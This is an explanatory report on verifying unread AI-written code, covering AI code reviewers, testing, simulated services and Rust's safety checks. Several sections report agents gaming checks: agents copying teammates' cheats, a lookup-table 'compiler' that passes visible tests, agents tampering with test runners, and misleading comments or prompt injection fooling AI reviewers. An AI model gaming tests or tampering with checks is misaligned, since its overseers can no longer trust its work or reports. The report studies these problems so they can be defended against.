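Aviator replies that a plan doesn't have to be as exact as a programming language. Product managers and engineers would write it together, store it with the code and take responsibility for it, and a separate agent would check the result against each criterion in the plan. Other tools would look for security holes and try to break the program. This partly answers the objection, because several people are more likely than one to notice an ambiguity, and general security checks can find some faults that the plan doesn't cover. But no check against the plan will find a requirement that everyone forgot, and the people who wrote the plan won't know how the code works.

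Aviator tried the method on one feature. The team spent two days writing and reviewing the plan, and an agent then wrote about 6,000 lines of code. A second agent took six minutes to check the code against 65 criteria and found that it met 60, failed 4 and partly met 1. The planning also exposed problems that Aviator says would have meant redoing the whole feature later.

This may not have saved the team any time. At McIntosh and colleagues' limit of 200 lines an hour, reading 6,000 lines takes 30 hours, and two people planning for two full days spend about 32. The planning may still have been the better use of those hours, because it prevented mistakes that a code reviewer would have found too late. But even with a detailed plan, the agent missed or only partly met five criteria, so the code still needed checking after the plan was approved. Aviator doesn't report whether anyone confirmed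 the 60 passes.

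## AI systems that review code

Meta's RADAR and Aviator's plan-based method both have a language model check code that no person reads. The assurance this gives depends on how many faults the model catches and whether it misses the same faults as the agent that wrote the code.

### From a change to a list of comments

The simplest AI reviewer sends the edited lines to a language model and asks it to list problems. Newer ones are agents that can also open other files, search the project and run commands. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* recorded how ten models worked through such reviews. Each agent received the change, its title and description, and a copy of the project with its history up to that point. It usually began with the edits and the history, then spent about three quarters of its steps reading and searching files. Only 8 percent of the steps ran code. It finished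 by listing its findings, most serious first. Claude Opus 5, the best of the ten, took about ten minutes and $2.97 per change.

Such an agent could check where the program calls the bill-splitting function to see whether n can ever be zero. It could also search for similar code and find that the tips function has the same fault. Trębacz (2025) reported in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that OpenAI's reviewer did much better when given the whole project than when given only the edits.

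Many findings from AI reviewers are wrong or trivial, so some tools filter their findings before showing them to developers. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes several agents that search for bugs in parallel, then check each suspected bug and rank the ones that remain. The developer gets one overview comment and comments on particular lines. In Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation, each finding has a severity label, such as "Important" or "Nit".

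Most AI reviewers on GitHub only comment. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, 2026) examined 3,109 reviewed changes and found none that an AI reviewer had formally approved or rejected on its own. A team can still let an AI reviewer decide whether a change is merged, as Meta did with RADAR and as Monperrus proposes for most changes.

### Precision, recall and ignored warnings

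Recall is the share of the faults in the code that a reviewer finds. Precision is the share of the reviewer's comments that are correct. A reviewer can raise its recall by commenting on everything suspicious, but its precision then falls. Suppose 100 changes contain 10 faults, and a team tries two AI reviewers:

| | Comments | Faults found | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy reviewer | 40 | 8 | 20% | 80% |
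| Quiet reviewer | 8 | 6 | 75% | 60% |

The noisy reviewer finds more faults, but four out of five of its comments waste the developers' time. If developers start checking only half of its comments, they will fix about four faults, compared with six if they read all of the quiet reviewer's comments.

As code improves, a smaller share of the noisy reviewer's comments will be correct. If coding agents improve until 100 changes contain only 2 faults, and the reviewer still raises 32 false alarms, about 5 percent of its comments will be correct.

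Developers seem to ignore many AI comments. Chowdhury and Ferdous cite an earlier analysis in which developers acted on 60 percent of human comments, but on only 0.9 to 19.2 percent of comments from AI reviewers. Their own study suggests that noise in AI reviews leads to abandoned changes. Among changes that had comments but no formal verdict, projects merged 68.4 percent of those with only human reviewers and 45.2 percent of those with only AI reviewers. They also searched the AI comments on 98 abandoned changes for words associated with serious problems, such as crashes and security holes. For 60 percent of these changes, fewer than a third of the comments contained such words.

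This is weak evidence that the comments caused the lower merge rate. Maintainers may not bother to comment on a change they don't want, which leaves the AI as the only reviewer. Chowdhury and Ferdous didn't count keywords for merged changes, so the comments on those changes may have been just as noisy. A reviewer that finds real faults should also lower the merge rate.

### Tests on known faults

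Researchers measure how many bugs an AI reviewer misses by testing it on old changes that they know contain bugs. Merge rates can't show this. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* used 1,000 such changes from 98 public projects and counted a bug as found if one of the reviewer's first five comments identified it. Between February and July 2026, the highest share of bugs found rose from 47.7 to 71.9 percent.

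Results were up to 25.5 percent worse on 800 changes from two large company code bases than on the public projects. Fewer of the bugs in the company code were visible in the edited lines, but that explains only about a fifth of the gap. The models' training data may also have included later fixes from the public projects, in which case the 71.9 percent would overstate performance on private code.

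*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reported a much lower figure. The best systems it tested found about a third of 174 known defects in Python projects. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because *CR-Bench-v2* tested older models. Both studies tested GPT-5-mini. It found 33.7 percent of the defects in *CR-Bench-v2*, all of which users had reported after release, and 33.4 percent of the bugs in the other benchmark that people had found only after the merge.

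*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents on a benchmark of 265 security vulnerabilities from nine widely used projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. The agents reviewed the code changes that had introduced the vulnerabilities and got credit only if they explained the cause correctly. The share of vulnerabilities they caught ranged from 32.5 percent for MiniMax M3 to 78.1 percent for Grok 4.6, and was lower for flaws that involved several files.

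In 68 percent of the cases where an agent missed a flaw, it had commented on a file that contained the flaw but described a different problem. For example, a nine-line change to the download tool curl allowed the program to keep using memory it had already freed. All eight agents commented on the right file, but four reported a memory leak and three reported a logic error.

Precision is harder to measure, because an unexpected comment may point to a real fault that nobody has recorded. *When Does a Second Model Help?* planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and scripts, and found precision between 21 and 35 percent. It counted every correct comment about an unplanted error as a false alarm, so true precision was probably higher. Osmani cites a benchmark from early 2026 that put the precision of CodeRabbit, a widely used tool, at about 49 percent.

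### The same bugs, people and agents

Human reviewers had caught half of the 1,000 public bugs before the code was merged and missed the other half. Claude Opus 5 found 79.6 percent of the bugs they had caught and 64.2 percent of those they had missed. If the agent had replaced the human reviewers in these projects, it would have missed about a fifth of the bugs they caught but found almost two thirds of those they missed.

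The researchers chose the even split, so it doesn't show that people catch 50 percent of bugs. The benchmark also leaves out faults that nobody has found yet. People were relatively better at catching problems that make code hard to maintain, while agents were better at catching severe bugs and those that make a program unreliable.

An AI reviewer is cheap enough to be worth using even when faults are rare. Suppose it catches 64 percent of serious faults, and each review costs $3 plus $20 of a developer's time to read the comments. If a serious fault causes a $5,000 loss, the AI review pays for itself once about 0.7 percent of changes have one. For the $50 human review in the earlier example, the threshold is 3.3 percent.

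The agent also leaves fewer faults for people to find. If 10 percent of changes had a serious fault and the agent caught 71.9 percent of those faults, 2.8 percent of changes would still have one, and the $50 human review would no longer be worth its cost. This supports Monperrus's claim about costs for ordinary changes, as long as the agent does as well on a team's own code as on public projects.

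### What the companies report

The makers of AI reviewers publish figures from their own use of them:

- Anthropic reports that its engineers marked under 1 percent of findings as incorrect. The tool had something to report on 84 percent of changes of more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, and on 31 percent of those under 50 lines. According to Osmani, the share of Anthropic's changes that received a substantive review rose from 16 to 54 percent.
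- OpenAI has its reviewer check every internal change. Trębacz reports that over 80 percent of developers' reactions to it were positive. According to Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in a post also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, authors changed their code in response to 52.7 percent of its comments. OpenAI deliberately gave up some recall for higher precision.
- GitHub reports 60 million reviews by its Copilot reviewer, and says that more than one in five reviews on the site involves an agent, according to Osmani.

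GitHub's figures measure only how much people use the tool. Anthropic's 1 percent probably understates the false alarms, because a developer who ignores a wrong comment may not bother to mark it. OpenAI's 52.7 percent is stronger evidence, because changing code takes effort. It is also far above the rates for AI comments in the analysis that Chowdhury and Ferdous cite.

But all of these figures describe the comments a reviewer made, not the defects it missed. In the study by Pereira and colleagues, language models acting as judges rated 78 percent of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist as useful, but the tool found only 8.1 percent of the known defects. A team that relies on its developers' satisfaction to judge such a tool could overestimate how many defects it catches.

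### When two reviewers miss the same fault

A second reviewer is an obvious remedy for missed faults. If each of two reviewers misses 20 percent of faults, and their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. But some faults are hard for everyone, and models that learned from similar data may have similar blind spots. The correlation r measures this. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both reviewers miss exactly the same faults. The share that both miss is then

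0.2 × 0.2 + r × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.04 + 0.16r

| Correlation | Both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewer from the same model family as the coding agent offers little independent checking because the two share training data, and that without a separate statement of what the program should do, the reviewer can only compare the code with itself. This concern applies to OpenAI, where versions of the same Codex model write and review the code.

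The published counts from three studies are detailed enough to work out r for real pairs of reviewers:

| Reviewers | Each misses | Both miss | If independent | r | Counts from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 sol and GPT-6 sol | 44% and 24% | 22% | 10% | 0.56 | Yang and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in two different review programs | 26% and 18% | 14% | 5% | 0.55 | Yang and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 63% and 57% | 43% | 36% | 0.31 | *When Does a Second Model Help?* |
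| Human reviewers and Claude Opus 5 | 50% and 28% | 18% | 14% | 0.17 | *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* |

The correlation between related models is substantial, but they are far from identical reviewers. It is lower between models from different companies, and between a person and a model, as one would expect if shared training matters. But each study used different faults, only a third of the material behind the third row was code, and the last value depends partly on the even split between caught and missed bugs.

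Adding more models soon stops helping. By Yang and colleagues' counts, the three best agents, from three companies, together missed 10 percent of the vulnerabilities. They would have missed about 1 percent if their errors had been independent. All eight agents missed the same 23 vulnerabilities, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Yang and colleagues can't tell whether the overlap comes from shared training, unusually hard vulnerabilities or mistakes in the grading.

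Direct tests of mixing models have given modest results. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7 percent of the planted errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7 percent. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from adding a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, which combined three reviews of each change, three runs of GPT-5.6 sol found 60.8 percent of the bugs within the first five comments, and three different models found 59.8 percent. A single run found 57.3 percent at less than a third of the cost.

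Osmani is more optimistic about mixing tools, and cites an engineer who ran four of them on 146 changes. Of the 617 places that received a comment, 93.4 percent were flagged by only one tool. But this measures how much the tools' comments overlap, not whether they miss the same faults. Four tools that raised many different false alarms would produce the same pattern even if they all missed the same serious bug.

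### Judging its own code

An agent that reviews its own work may also be lenient. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to fix software problems and then rate the fixes. When a model saw its fix in a new conversation, it rated a working fix above a broken one about 99 percent of the time. The figure fell to 89 percent when the model gave the rating in the same response as the fix, mainly because it overrated broken code. In one security test, models were five times as likely to approve a dangerous change if they rated it in the same conversation where they had written it.

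Models were more lenient when the code appeared as their own earlier output. Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, and neither did letting it reason for longer. Reviewing the code in a fresh conversation avoids this bias and takes little effort, so there is hardly any reason not to do it. Khullar and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier, and newer ones may be less lenient.

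Starting a new session doesn't necessarily help a model find more errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Claude found 27.1 percent of the planted errors in a new session and 28.3 percent in the original one. Precision was somewhat higher in the new session, but the overall difference wasn't significant.

Some apparent favouritism is a preference for style. *Style, Not Self* (2026) had models choose between two solutions without knowing who wrote them. Claude Haiku picked its own over DeepSeek's 75 percent of the time, but two other models also preferred Claude's, in about 64 percent of cases. When only one solution had an explanation inside the code, Claude picked that one 84 percent of the time. After the researchers removed such surface differences, they found no significant self-preference. A reviewer with this preference for style may be too lenient on any well-documented change,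 whoever wrote it.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

The calculations so far assume that faults are independent, which is wrong if agents learn bad habits from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments in which about 20,000 agents had to solve programming problems. One of the tests was faulty, so correct code failed it. Agents could submit correct code anyway, report the test, or cheat by writing code specifically to pass it, which the instructions forbade.

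When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, which marked each submission as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Models differed widely, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

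Vaid then added an AI reviewer that read the code, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing the cheats in the record, nearly all of them marked as rejected. The agents apparently learned how to pass the test from the rejected code.

A team could therefore keep rejected code out of other agents' sight, though Vaid didn't test this. Warnings did reduce cheating. When one agent had cheated and its code carried no label, 61 of 80 teammates copied the cheat. One warning from an honest agent reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. A warning was much less effective once the record had marked a cheat as accepted, and 82 percent still cheated.

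The habit also carried over to new problems within the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rate was 39 percent, so starting a new conversation removed most of the effect.

Vaid's experiments show that a single wrong approval can do more harm than the one defect it lets through. But the agents were writing code, not reviewing it, so the experiments don't show whether an AI reviewer becomes more lenient after seeing cheats accepted. The problems were also unusual, because no honest solution could pass every test.

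### Text that misleads the reviewer

An AI reviewer reads the comments and description in a change as well as the code, and it may believe them even when they are wrong. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* describes a change to the browser-testing tool Selenium that contained a faulty condition. A code comment and the change's description both explained what the condition was meant to do, and every model accepted the condition as correct, although it did something else.

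Nobody meant to deceive the reviewer in that case, but an attacker could deliberately write a false reassurance, as well as the hidden instructions used in prompt injection. The same false comment may mislead several models, so adding reviewers is only a partial answer. Hiding the comments and description from one reviewer would remove some of the misleading text, but it would also remove the author's explanation of the change's purpose. Without that explanation, a reviewer can't tell whether rounding down a bill is a mistake or intentional.

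### Running the code and reporting doubt

A false comment can't change what a program does when it runs, so an AI reviewer that runs the code has evidence that doesn't depend on what the author says about it. If the code splits 1,000 cents among three people, the reviewer will see that the shares add up to 999, but it still has to know that they should add up to 1,000.

Claude Opus 5 ran code in 9.7 percent of its steps, more than GPT-5.6 sol did, and this helped it catch a few bugs that other models missed. In one review, it installed development tools and built a small test to prove that a file was missing from the finished program. These are individual cases, and the study didn't test whether making agents run more code would raise the share of bugs they find.

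Monperrus's plan also depends on AI reviewers reporting when they are unsure. Yang and colleagues came closest to testing this when they compared GPT-5.6 sol with and without OpenAI's Codex Security, an add-on for security reviews. With the add-on, the model reported fewer findings, and its recall fell from 55.8 to 47.5 percent. It found 31 vulnerabilities only without the add-on, and with the add-on it left no comment on 21 of them. If the tool leaves no comment both on safe changes and on changes it is unsure about, a person can't tell which changes to read.

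An AI reviewer would have to flag its doubts explicitly, and those doubts would have to match its mistakes. That may be difficult, because AI reviewers gave a definite but wrong diagnosis for most of the vulnerabilities they missed. Such a comment usually points to the right file, so it can still help a person who follows it up. But if another agent fixes only the problem described, the comment disappears from the queue and the vulnerability stays in the code.

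## Tests and simulated environments

Tests are the oldest substitute for reading code. How much a team can learn from testing a program nobody has read depends on which inputs the tests cover and who decided what the right results are.

### Four ways to test a small function

Most tests are examples. A programmer picks an input, works out the right answer and writes both down. Two example tests for the bill-splitting function might look like this:

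```python
assert split_bill(900, 3) == [300, 300, 300]
assert split_bill(1000, 4) == [250, 250, 250, 250]
```

Both tests pass and they run every line of the function, so its coverage, the share of lines that the tests execute, is 100 percent. But the function loses a cent when three people split 1,000.

A property-based test states a general rule and leaves it to software to make up the inputs. Here the rule is that the shares add up to the total:

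```python
assert sum(split_bill(total, n)) == total
```

A testing tool tries this with, say, a hundred random totals and group sizes. For 1,000 cents and three people, the shares add up to 999 and the test fails. Such cases are easy to find. If groups have between 1 and 10 people, about 71 percent of random bills don't divide evenly, so the chance that none of ten random bills reveals the fault is about one in 200,000.

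But one rule is rarely enough. A function that charges the first person the whole bill and everyone else nothing would also pass this test. The programmer also has to require that there are n shares and that no two differ by more than a cent.

Fuzzing is running a program on huge numbers of malformed or hostile inputs, usually to make it crash. A fuzzer would soon try zero people and crash the function. It would probably also try −2 people, for which Python returns an empty list, so nobody pays. A fuzzer that looked only for crashes would miss this, but one that also checked the rule about the total would catch it.

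Mutation testing checks a program's tests by using a tool to plant a small fault in the program and see whether any test fails. If the tool makes the function return one share too many, both example tests fail, as they should. If it replaces the double slash with a single slash, so that Python divides without rounding, both still pass, because 900 divides evenly by three and 1,000 by four. The undetected fault shows that no test covers a bill with a remainder. Someone then has to add such a test and decide what the right answer is.

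### StrongDM's software factory

StrongDM sells software that controls who can use a company's systems. In February 2026, its co-founder announced that a three-person team there had stopped reading code. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) gives two rules, that people must not write code and must not review it. Instead, people write specifications and describe how the product should behave, and agents write and test code until it fits the descriptions.

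The team began in July 2025 with ordinary tests, and the agents took shortcuts. One was to write `return true`, which passes a narrow test by reporting success without doing any work. Agents could also rewrite tests stored alongside the code. The team therefore switched to scenarios, which are stories about someone using the whole product, and often kept them outside the codebase. For the bill-splitting program, a scenario might be that three friends share a $10 meal and the restaurant receives the full $10. Simulated users act out the story, and a language model can judge whether they got what they needed.

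StrongDM's product works with other companies' services, such as Okta, which manages logins, and the chat service Slack. Running thousands of scenarios an hour on the real services would exceed their usage limits, so the team had agents build working copies of Okta, Slack, Jira, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets. According to *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026), the agents worked from each service's public documentation, aiming for copies compatible with the popular programming libraries written for the real services. StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe* adds that the team compares each copy with the live service until it stops finding differences. The copies also let the team try out failures that would be dangerous on a live service.

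McCarthy measures success by "satisfaction", the fraction of runs that probably satisfied the user. A fraction suits products that contain language models, which may behave differently each time, but it gives every failure the same weight. If 10 of 1,000 runs test whether a former employee's access is cut off, and only those 10 fail, satisfaction is 99 percent even though former employees can still log in.

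Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that the model judging the runs may miss the same problems as the model that wrote the code, and that no industry standard defines what score is good enough. AI reviewers miss some of the same problems as each other, which supports the first objection. But judging a run is easier than reviewing code, because the judge can see what the program did.

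Nobody outside the company can tell how well the factory works. The team released two of its programs, one of them only as three text files from which an agent can build it. McCarthy doesn't report satisfaction scores, the number of defects found after release, or how customers fared. According to StrongDM's *Factory* site, the agents generate production code, so the company probably has some of these figures. Cost is also a concern, since McCarthy recommends spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models. Willison finds the method much less interesting at $20,000 a month.

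The security company Delinea completed its purchase of StrongDM in March 2026 (Ordman, 2026, *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization*). The sale is hardly evidence about the quality of unread code. In May, a member of the team published *How to Build Your Own Software Factory* (2026), which also has no results but is more cautious than the February rules. The author prefers to let routine work go through automatically and have risky work wait for a person, and warns that copies of outside services can stop matching the real ones.

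### A smaller factory with published figures

*Escaping the No-Code Platform by Building a Software Factory* (Cate, 2026) describes how Twill, a hiring marketplace, began to replace its old system with the help of coding agents. Two people now run the operation, and *What validation looks like in a two-person software factory* (Cate, 2026) reports that merges rose from 31 in April to 931 in November.

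At Twill, every change has to come with a small mutation test. The agent breaks its own fix, shows that a particular test now fails, restores the fix and records the result in the pull request. Other software repeats the check before merging. About 900 files of tests run against a real database, and dozens of further checks were each added because of an earlier bug or near miss. Twill spends more on running its checks than on AI.

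Hotfixes, urgent repairs to the live product, didn't increase with merges. Twill needed eight in August, when it launched the new platform, and seven were for defects. In November it needed four, and only one was for a defect. One urgent defect in 931 merges is about 0.1 percent, far below the 3.3 percent at which human review of an ordinary change pays for itself in the earlier example.

The true rate of serious faults is probably higher, because hotfixes cover only the faults that someone noticed and couldn't leave until the next release, and some of November's faults may not have surfaced yet. AI reviewers read Twill's changes, but a person still approves database changes and any visible design change, and someone signs in and clicks through the product after each release. The figures are encouraging for this mixture of checks, but they don't show what the tests achieve alone.

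### Passing the tests without doing the task

An agent that works towards passing a set of tests may produce a program that does little beyond passing them. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had agents build 30 programs, from a file parser to the core of an operating system. The agents could run a set of visible tests, most of which checked one feature at a time. A hidden set tested the same features in combination and required only what the specification already demanded. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often did much worse on the hidden ones.

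The most blatant case was a compiler for the programming language C. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and its own "compiler" just looked up the answers. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The software that chose between the attempts used the visible score, so it selected the lookup table.

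Deliberate cheating like this was rare. More often, the features worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones, partly because its code for grouping rows couldn't handle columns from two joined tables. Zhao and colleagues call any gap between the visible and hidden test scores "reward hacking", although much of it seems to result from poor design rather than an intent to cheat. In either case, a team that sees only the visible tests would be misled.

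The gap tended to grow with the size of the program. The worst gap was 21 percentage points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Stronger models had smaller gaps. The study's main agents used GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, so the agents of late 2026 would probably do better.

Human supervision and a large set of tests don't fully close the gap. Zhao and colleagues also tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human supervision. It passed all of the 900-plus test programs that guided its development, but only 83 percent of *SpecBench*'s hidden tests. It handled nearly all valid programs correctly but accepted some invalid ones, such as a program that passes three numbers to a function that takes two. The original tests had included only valid programs. Fuzzing might have exposed this if something had checked which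 programs the compiler should reject.

Showing agents more tests had mixed results. When agents could see tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points on the database task but rose by 25 points on the compiler task. Working towards the tests for longer can also widen the gap. In an earlier study published with *SpecBench*, agents tried to speed up small pieces of graphics-chip code. The share of tasks that improved on the visible measure was higher than the share that improved in realistic use, by 26 points after 10 steps and by 58 points after 100.

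Keeping tests hidden helps only if agents can't find or alter them. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes agents that tampered with the software that runs the tests, and others whose code checked for the file names that the tests used. Cheating can also take much less work than solving a task honestly. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long programming tasks, attempts to cheat used 5 to 45 percent as much text as honest solutions to the same task. Agents tried to cheat on 15 of the 20 tasks that the researchers audited, but no attempt earned any credit. Well-protected tests can therefore block many attempts to cheat, at least by agents like these.

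### Tests that repeat the author's mistake

An agent that isn't trying to cheat can still write a test that repeats a mistake it made in the function being tested, such as expecting three people to pay 333 cents each. The test will then fail if someone fixes the function.

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs that five models had written for standard programming exercises, then had the same models write tests. The tests caught 14 percent of the faults when a model wrote them in the conversation that contained the faulty program, and 25 percent when it wrote them in a new conversation from the task description alone.

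Both figures are low partly because the researchers chose faults that were hard to detect. Most of the models were also small, so frontier agents may do better. But the difference appeared in all five models, and asking them to reason step by step or check their own tests didn't remove it. Showing them the task description along with the code barely helped either, which suggests they relied on the code once they had seen it. Even deliberately vague descriptions led to better tests than the code did.

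Coverage did not reveal the problem, because the tests ran more than 95 percent of the lines in both cases. Tests written with the code in view often used an input for which the program gave a wrong answer. Konstantinou and colleagues think the problem was probably in the answers the tests expected. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) gives an example in which a test generated from faulty code required a comparison to be false, while a test generated from the correct code required it to be true.

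Mutation testing doesn't solve this problem, because it checks whether tests detect changes to the program's current behaviour, not whether that behaviour is right. A test that expects 333 from each person will fail if a tool plants a fault that changes the amount, so it looks like a strong test even if 333 is wrong.

Using a separate author is an easy improvement, since just starting a new conversation with the same model raised the share from 14 to 25 percent. A different model or a person might raise it further. But someone still has to decide what the program should do with the leftover cent.

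### What a clean run proves

Even good tests try only some of the possible inputs. Suppose that a program fails on a fraction p of the inputs it will meet in use, and that a team tests it on n of them, chosen independently at random. The chance that every run succeeds is

(1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small.

This chance falls to 5 percent when pn is about 3. If p were higher than 3/n, a perfect result would therefore be a surprise that happens less than one time in twenty. Statisticians express this by saying that, with 95 percent confidence, p is below about 3/n. The last column below applies this to a payment service that splits a million bills a day:

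| Runs without a failure | Failure rate is below | Bills that could still go wrong each day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Simulated services make it practical to run large numbers of tests. If a team like StrongDM's ran 3,000 scenarios an hour and none failed, after one hour it could be 95 percent confident that the failure rate was below 0.1 percent. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about six weeks.

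The bound holds only for inputs like those tried. If all 3,000 bills divide evenly, the faulty function passes every time and then fails on most real bills. Running one bill 3,000 times provides no more evidence than running it once, because the function always returns the same result for that bill. If the judge notices only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. If an agent repairs the program until it passes a set of 3,000 runs, the team needs 3,000 new ones, because the agent may have fitted the code to the old set. Hidden scenarios become less reliable tests for the same reason whenever a team tells the agent which ones failed.

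Some programs come close to meeting these conditions. In *Software 2.0*, Stannard describes one that splits typed computer commands into their parts, so that an AI assistant can recognise commands its user has already approved. Agents write the program, and Stannard rarely reads the code. Each version has to process thousands of commands, many from real use, which takes less than a minute. When the program gets a new command wrong, that command is added to the collection. Stannard thinks this works because the task is narrow, checking is quick and faults show up quickly in use. Most software isn't like that, and Stannard still advises people to read most of the code that AI writes.

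### Gradual release

Real users will supply inputs that nobody thought to test, so a team can limit the damage by giving a new version to 1 percent of users first, watching for problems, and extending it to everyone over hours or days. If errors rise, software can switch those users back to the old version before anyone finds the cause.

Suppose a new version of the payment service gets one bill in 1,000 wrong. If everyone receives it at once, about 1,000 bills go wrong on the first day. If only 1 percent of users receive it, about 10 do. Limiting the damage this way changes whether human review is worth its cost. In the earlier example, a serious fault cost $5,000, and review paid for itself when more than 3.3 percent of changes had one. If gradual release cuts the average loss to $500, that threshold rises to 33 percent, and few teams would accept such a high rate of serious faults from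 either a person or an AI.

Automatic reversal works only if the fault produces a signal that software can recognise. A crash produces one, but a lost cent goes unnoticed unless the team keeps checking that the money collected equals the bills. The team can use the rule from the property-based test for this check in the live product. The method also needs plenty of users. If a company splits 1,000 bills a day, a 1 percent release would handle only 10 of them daily and take 300 days to reach 3,000.

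Switching back doesn't restore deleted data, so Twill first tests database changes on a restored copy of the live data and counts the rows each change will affect. A person checks those counts before the change goes ahead.

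## Languages and checkers that rule out whole classes of error

Tests run a program on some of its inputs. A type checker reads the code without running it and can rule out one kind of fault for every input. It doesn't need a description of what the program is for, because some operations, such as dividing by zero or using memory that the program has already released, are wrong in almost any program.

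### A type for numbers other than zero

In many languages, every value has a type, such as whole number or text. The type checker starts with the smallest parts of an expression and works outwards. It applies a rule for each operation (a whole number plus a whole number gives a whole number) and compares what each function receives and returns with what the function declares. If there is a mismatch, the compiler reports an error and produces no program.

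In Rust, a language with strict checks, the bill-splitting function could look like this:

```rust
fn split_bill(total: u64, n: NonZeroU64) -> Vec<u64> {
    let share = total / n;
    vec![share; n.get() as usize]
}
```

A `u64` is a whole number that can't be negative, and a `NonZeroU64` can't be zero either. These types rule out the crash with zero people and the empty list that the Python version returns for −2 people. Code that passes the number of diners as an ordinary integer won't compile. It has to convert the integer first, which gives either a non-zero number or nothing, so whoever writes the code has to decide what happens when there are no diners.

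The lost cent remains, because 333, 333 and 333 are all valid whole numbers. To require that the shares add up to the bill, programmers need a language or tool such as Dafny, Verus or Lean, in which they can state and prove such rules.

### How Rust prevents memory errors

In C and C++, programmers often decide for themselves when to release memory. A program that uses memory after releasing it may read whatever the computer has stored there since, such as another user's password. The flaw in curl that seven of eight AI reviewers misdiagnosed was this kind of error.

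Rust prevents this with rules about ownership. Each value has one owner, and the program releases the memory when the owner is finished with it. Other code can borrow the value, but only as any number of readers or a single writer, and nobody may keep a borrowed value longer than the owner does. This program breaks the last rule:

```rust
let bill = String::from("Table 4: $10");
let table = &bill[0..7];
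drop(bill);
println!("{table}");
```

The second line borrows the words "Table 4" from the bill. The third releases the bill's memory, and the fourth tries to print the borrowed words. Rust's compiler rejects the program. A similar program in C would compile and might print the right words during a test.

Some code can't follow these rules, for example when it controls hardware or calls a library written in C. Programmers put such code in a block marked `unsafe`, where Rust allows a few extra operations and relies on the programmer to use them correctly. The other checks still apply there. *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++* (Kobzol, 2026) explains that nearly every memory error in Rust requires `unsafe` somewhere.

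The `unsafe` code that causes a memory error may be in somebody else's library. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) describes how Microsoft's FORGE Lab used an AI scanner to find memory errors in the library that comes with Rust. A program written entirely in safe Rust could trigger some of them, because the library contains `unsafe` code that wrongly depended on other code behaving correctly.

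### Google's results with Rust in Android

The best-known figures on Rust come from Google's Android team, which writes much of its new low-level code in the language. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, reports that memory errors made up less than 20 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025, compared with an industry norm of about 70 percent. In Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, the team had found one potential memory vulnerability, which it fixed before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, against a historical figure of about 1,000 per million for Android's C and C++ code.

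One case is a small sample, but even if the true average for that much code were five cases, the density would still be a thousandth of the figure for C and C++. A more serious weakness of the comparison is that people have had far longer to find faults in the older code than in the Rust code.

Rust changes also needed about 20 percent fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25 percent less time in review. Among medium and large changes, the team rolled back Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes. This lower rollback rate suggests that reviewers didn't save time by reading less carefully.

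Vander Stoep compared only changes by Android's own developers, many of whom use both languages, but nobody assigned changes to Rust or C++ at random. If developers use Rust mostly for new components and C++ for repairs to old ones, the C++ changes would be riskier in any language. The figures also don't separate AI-written code from human-written code. Google has continued to expand its use of Rust. BGR's *Your Google Pixel 10 Just Got A Major Security Upgrade* reports that Google announced a Rust component for the Pixel 10's modem in April 2026.

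### Tracing data through a program

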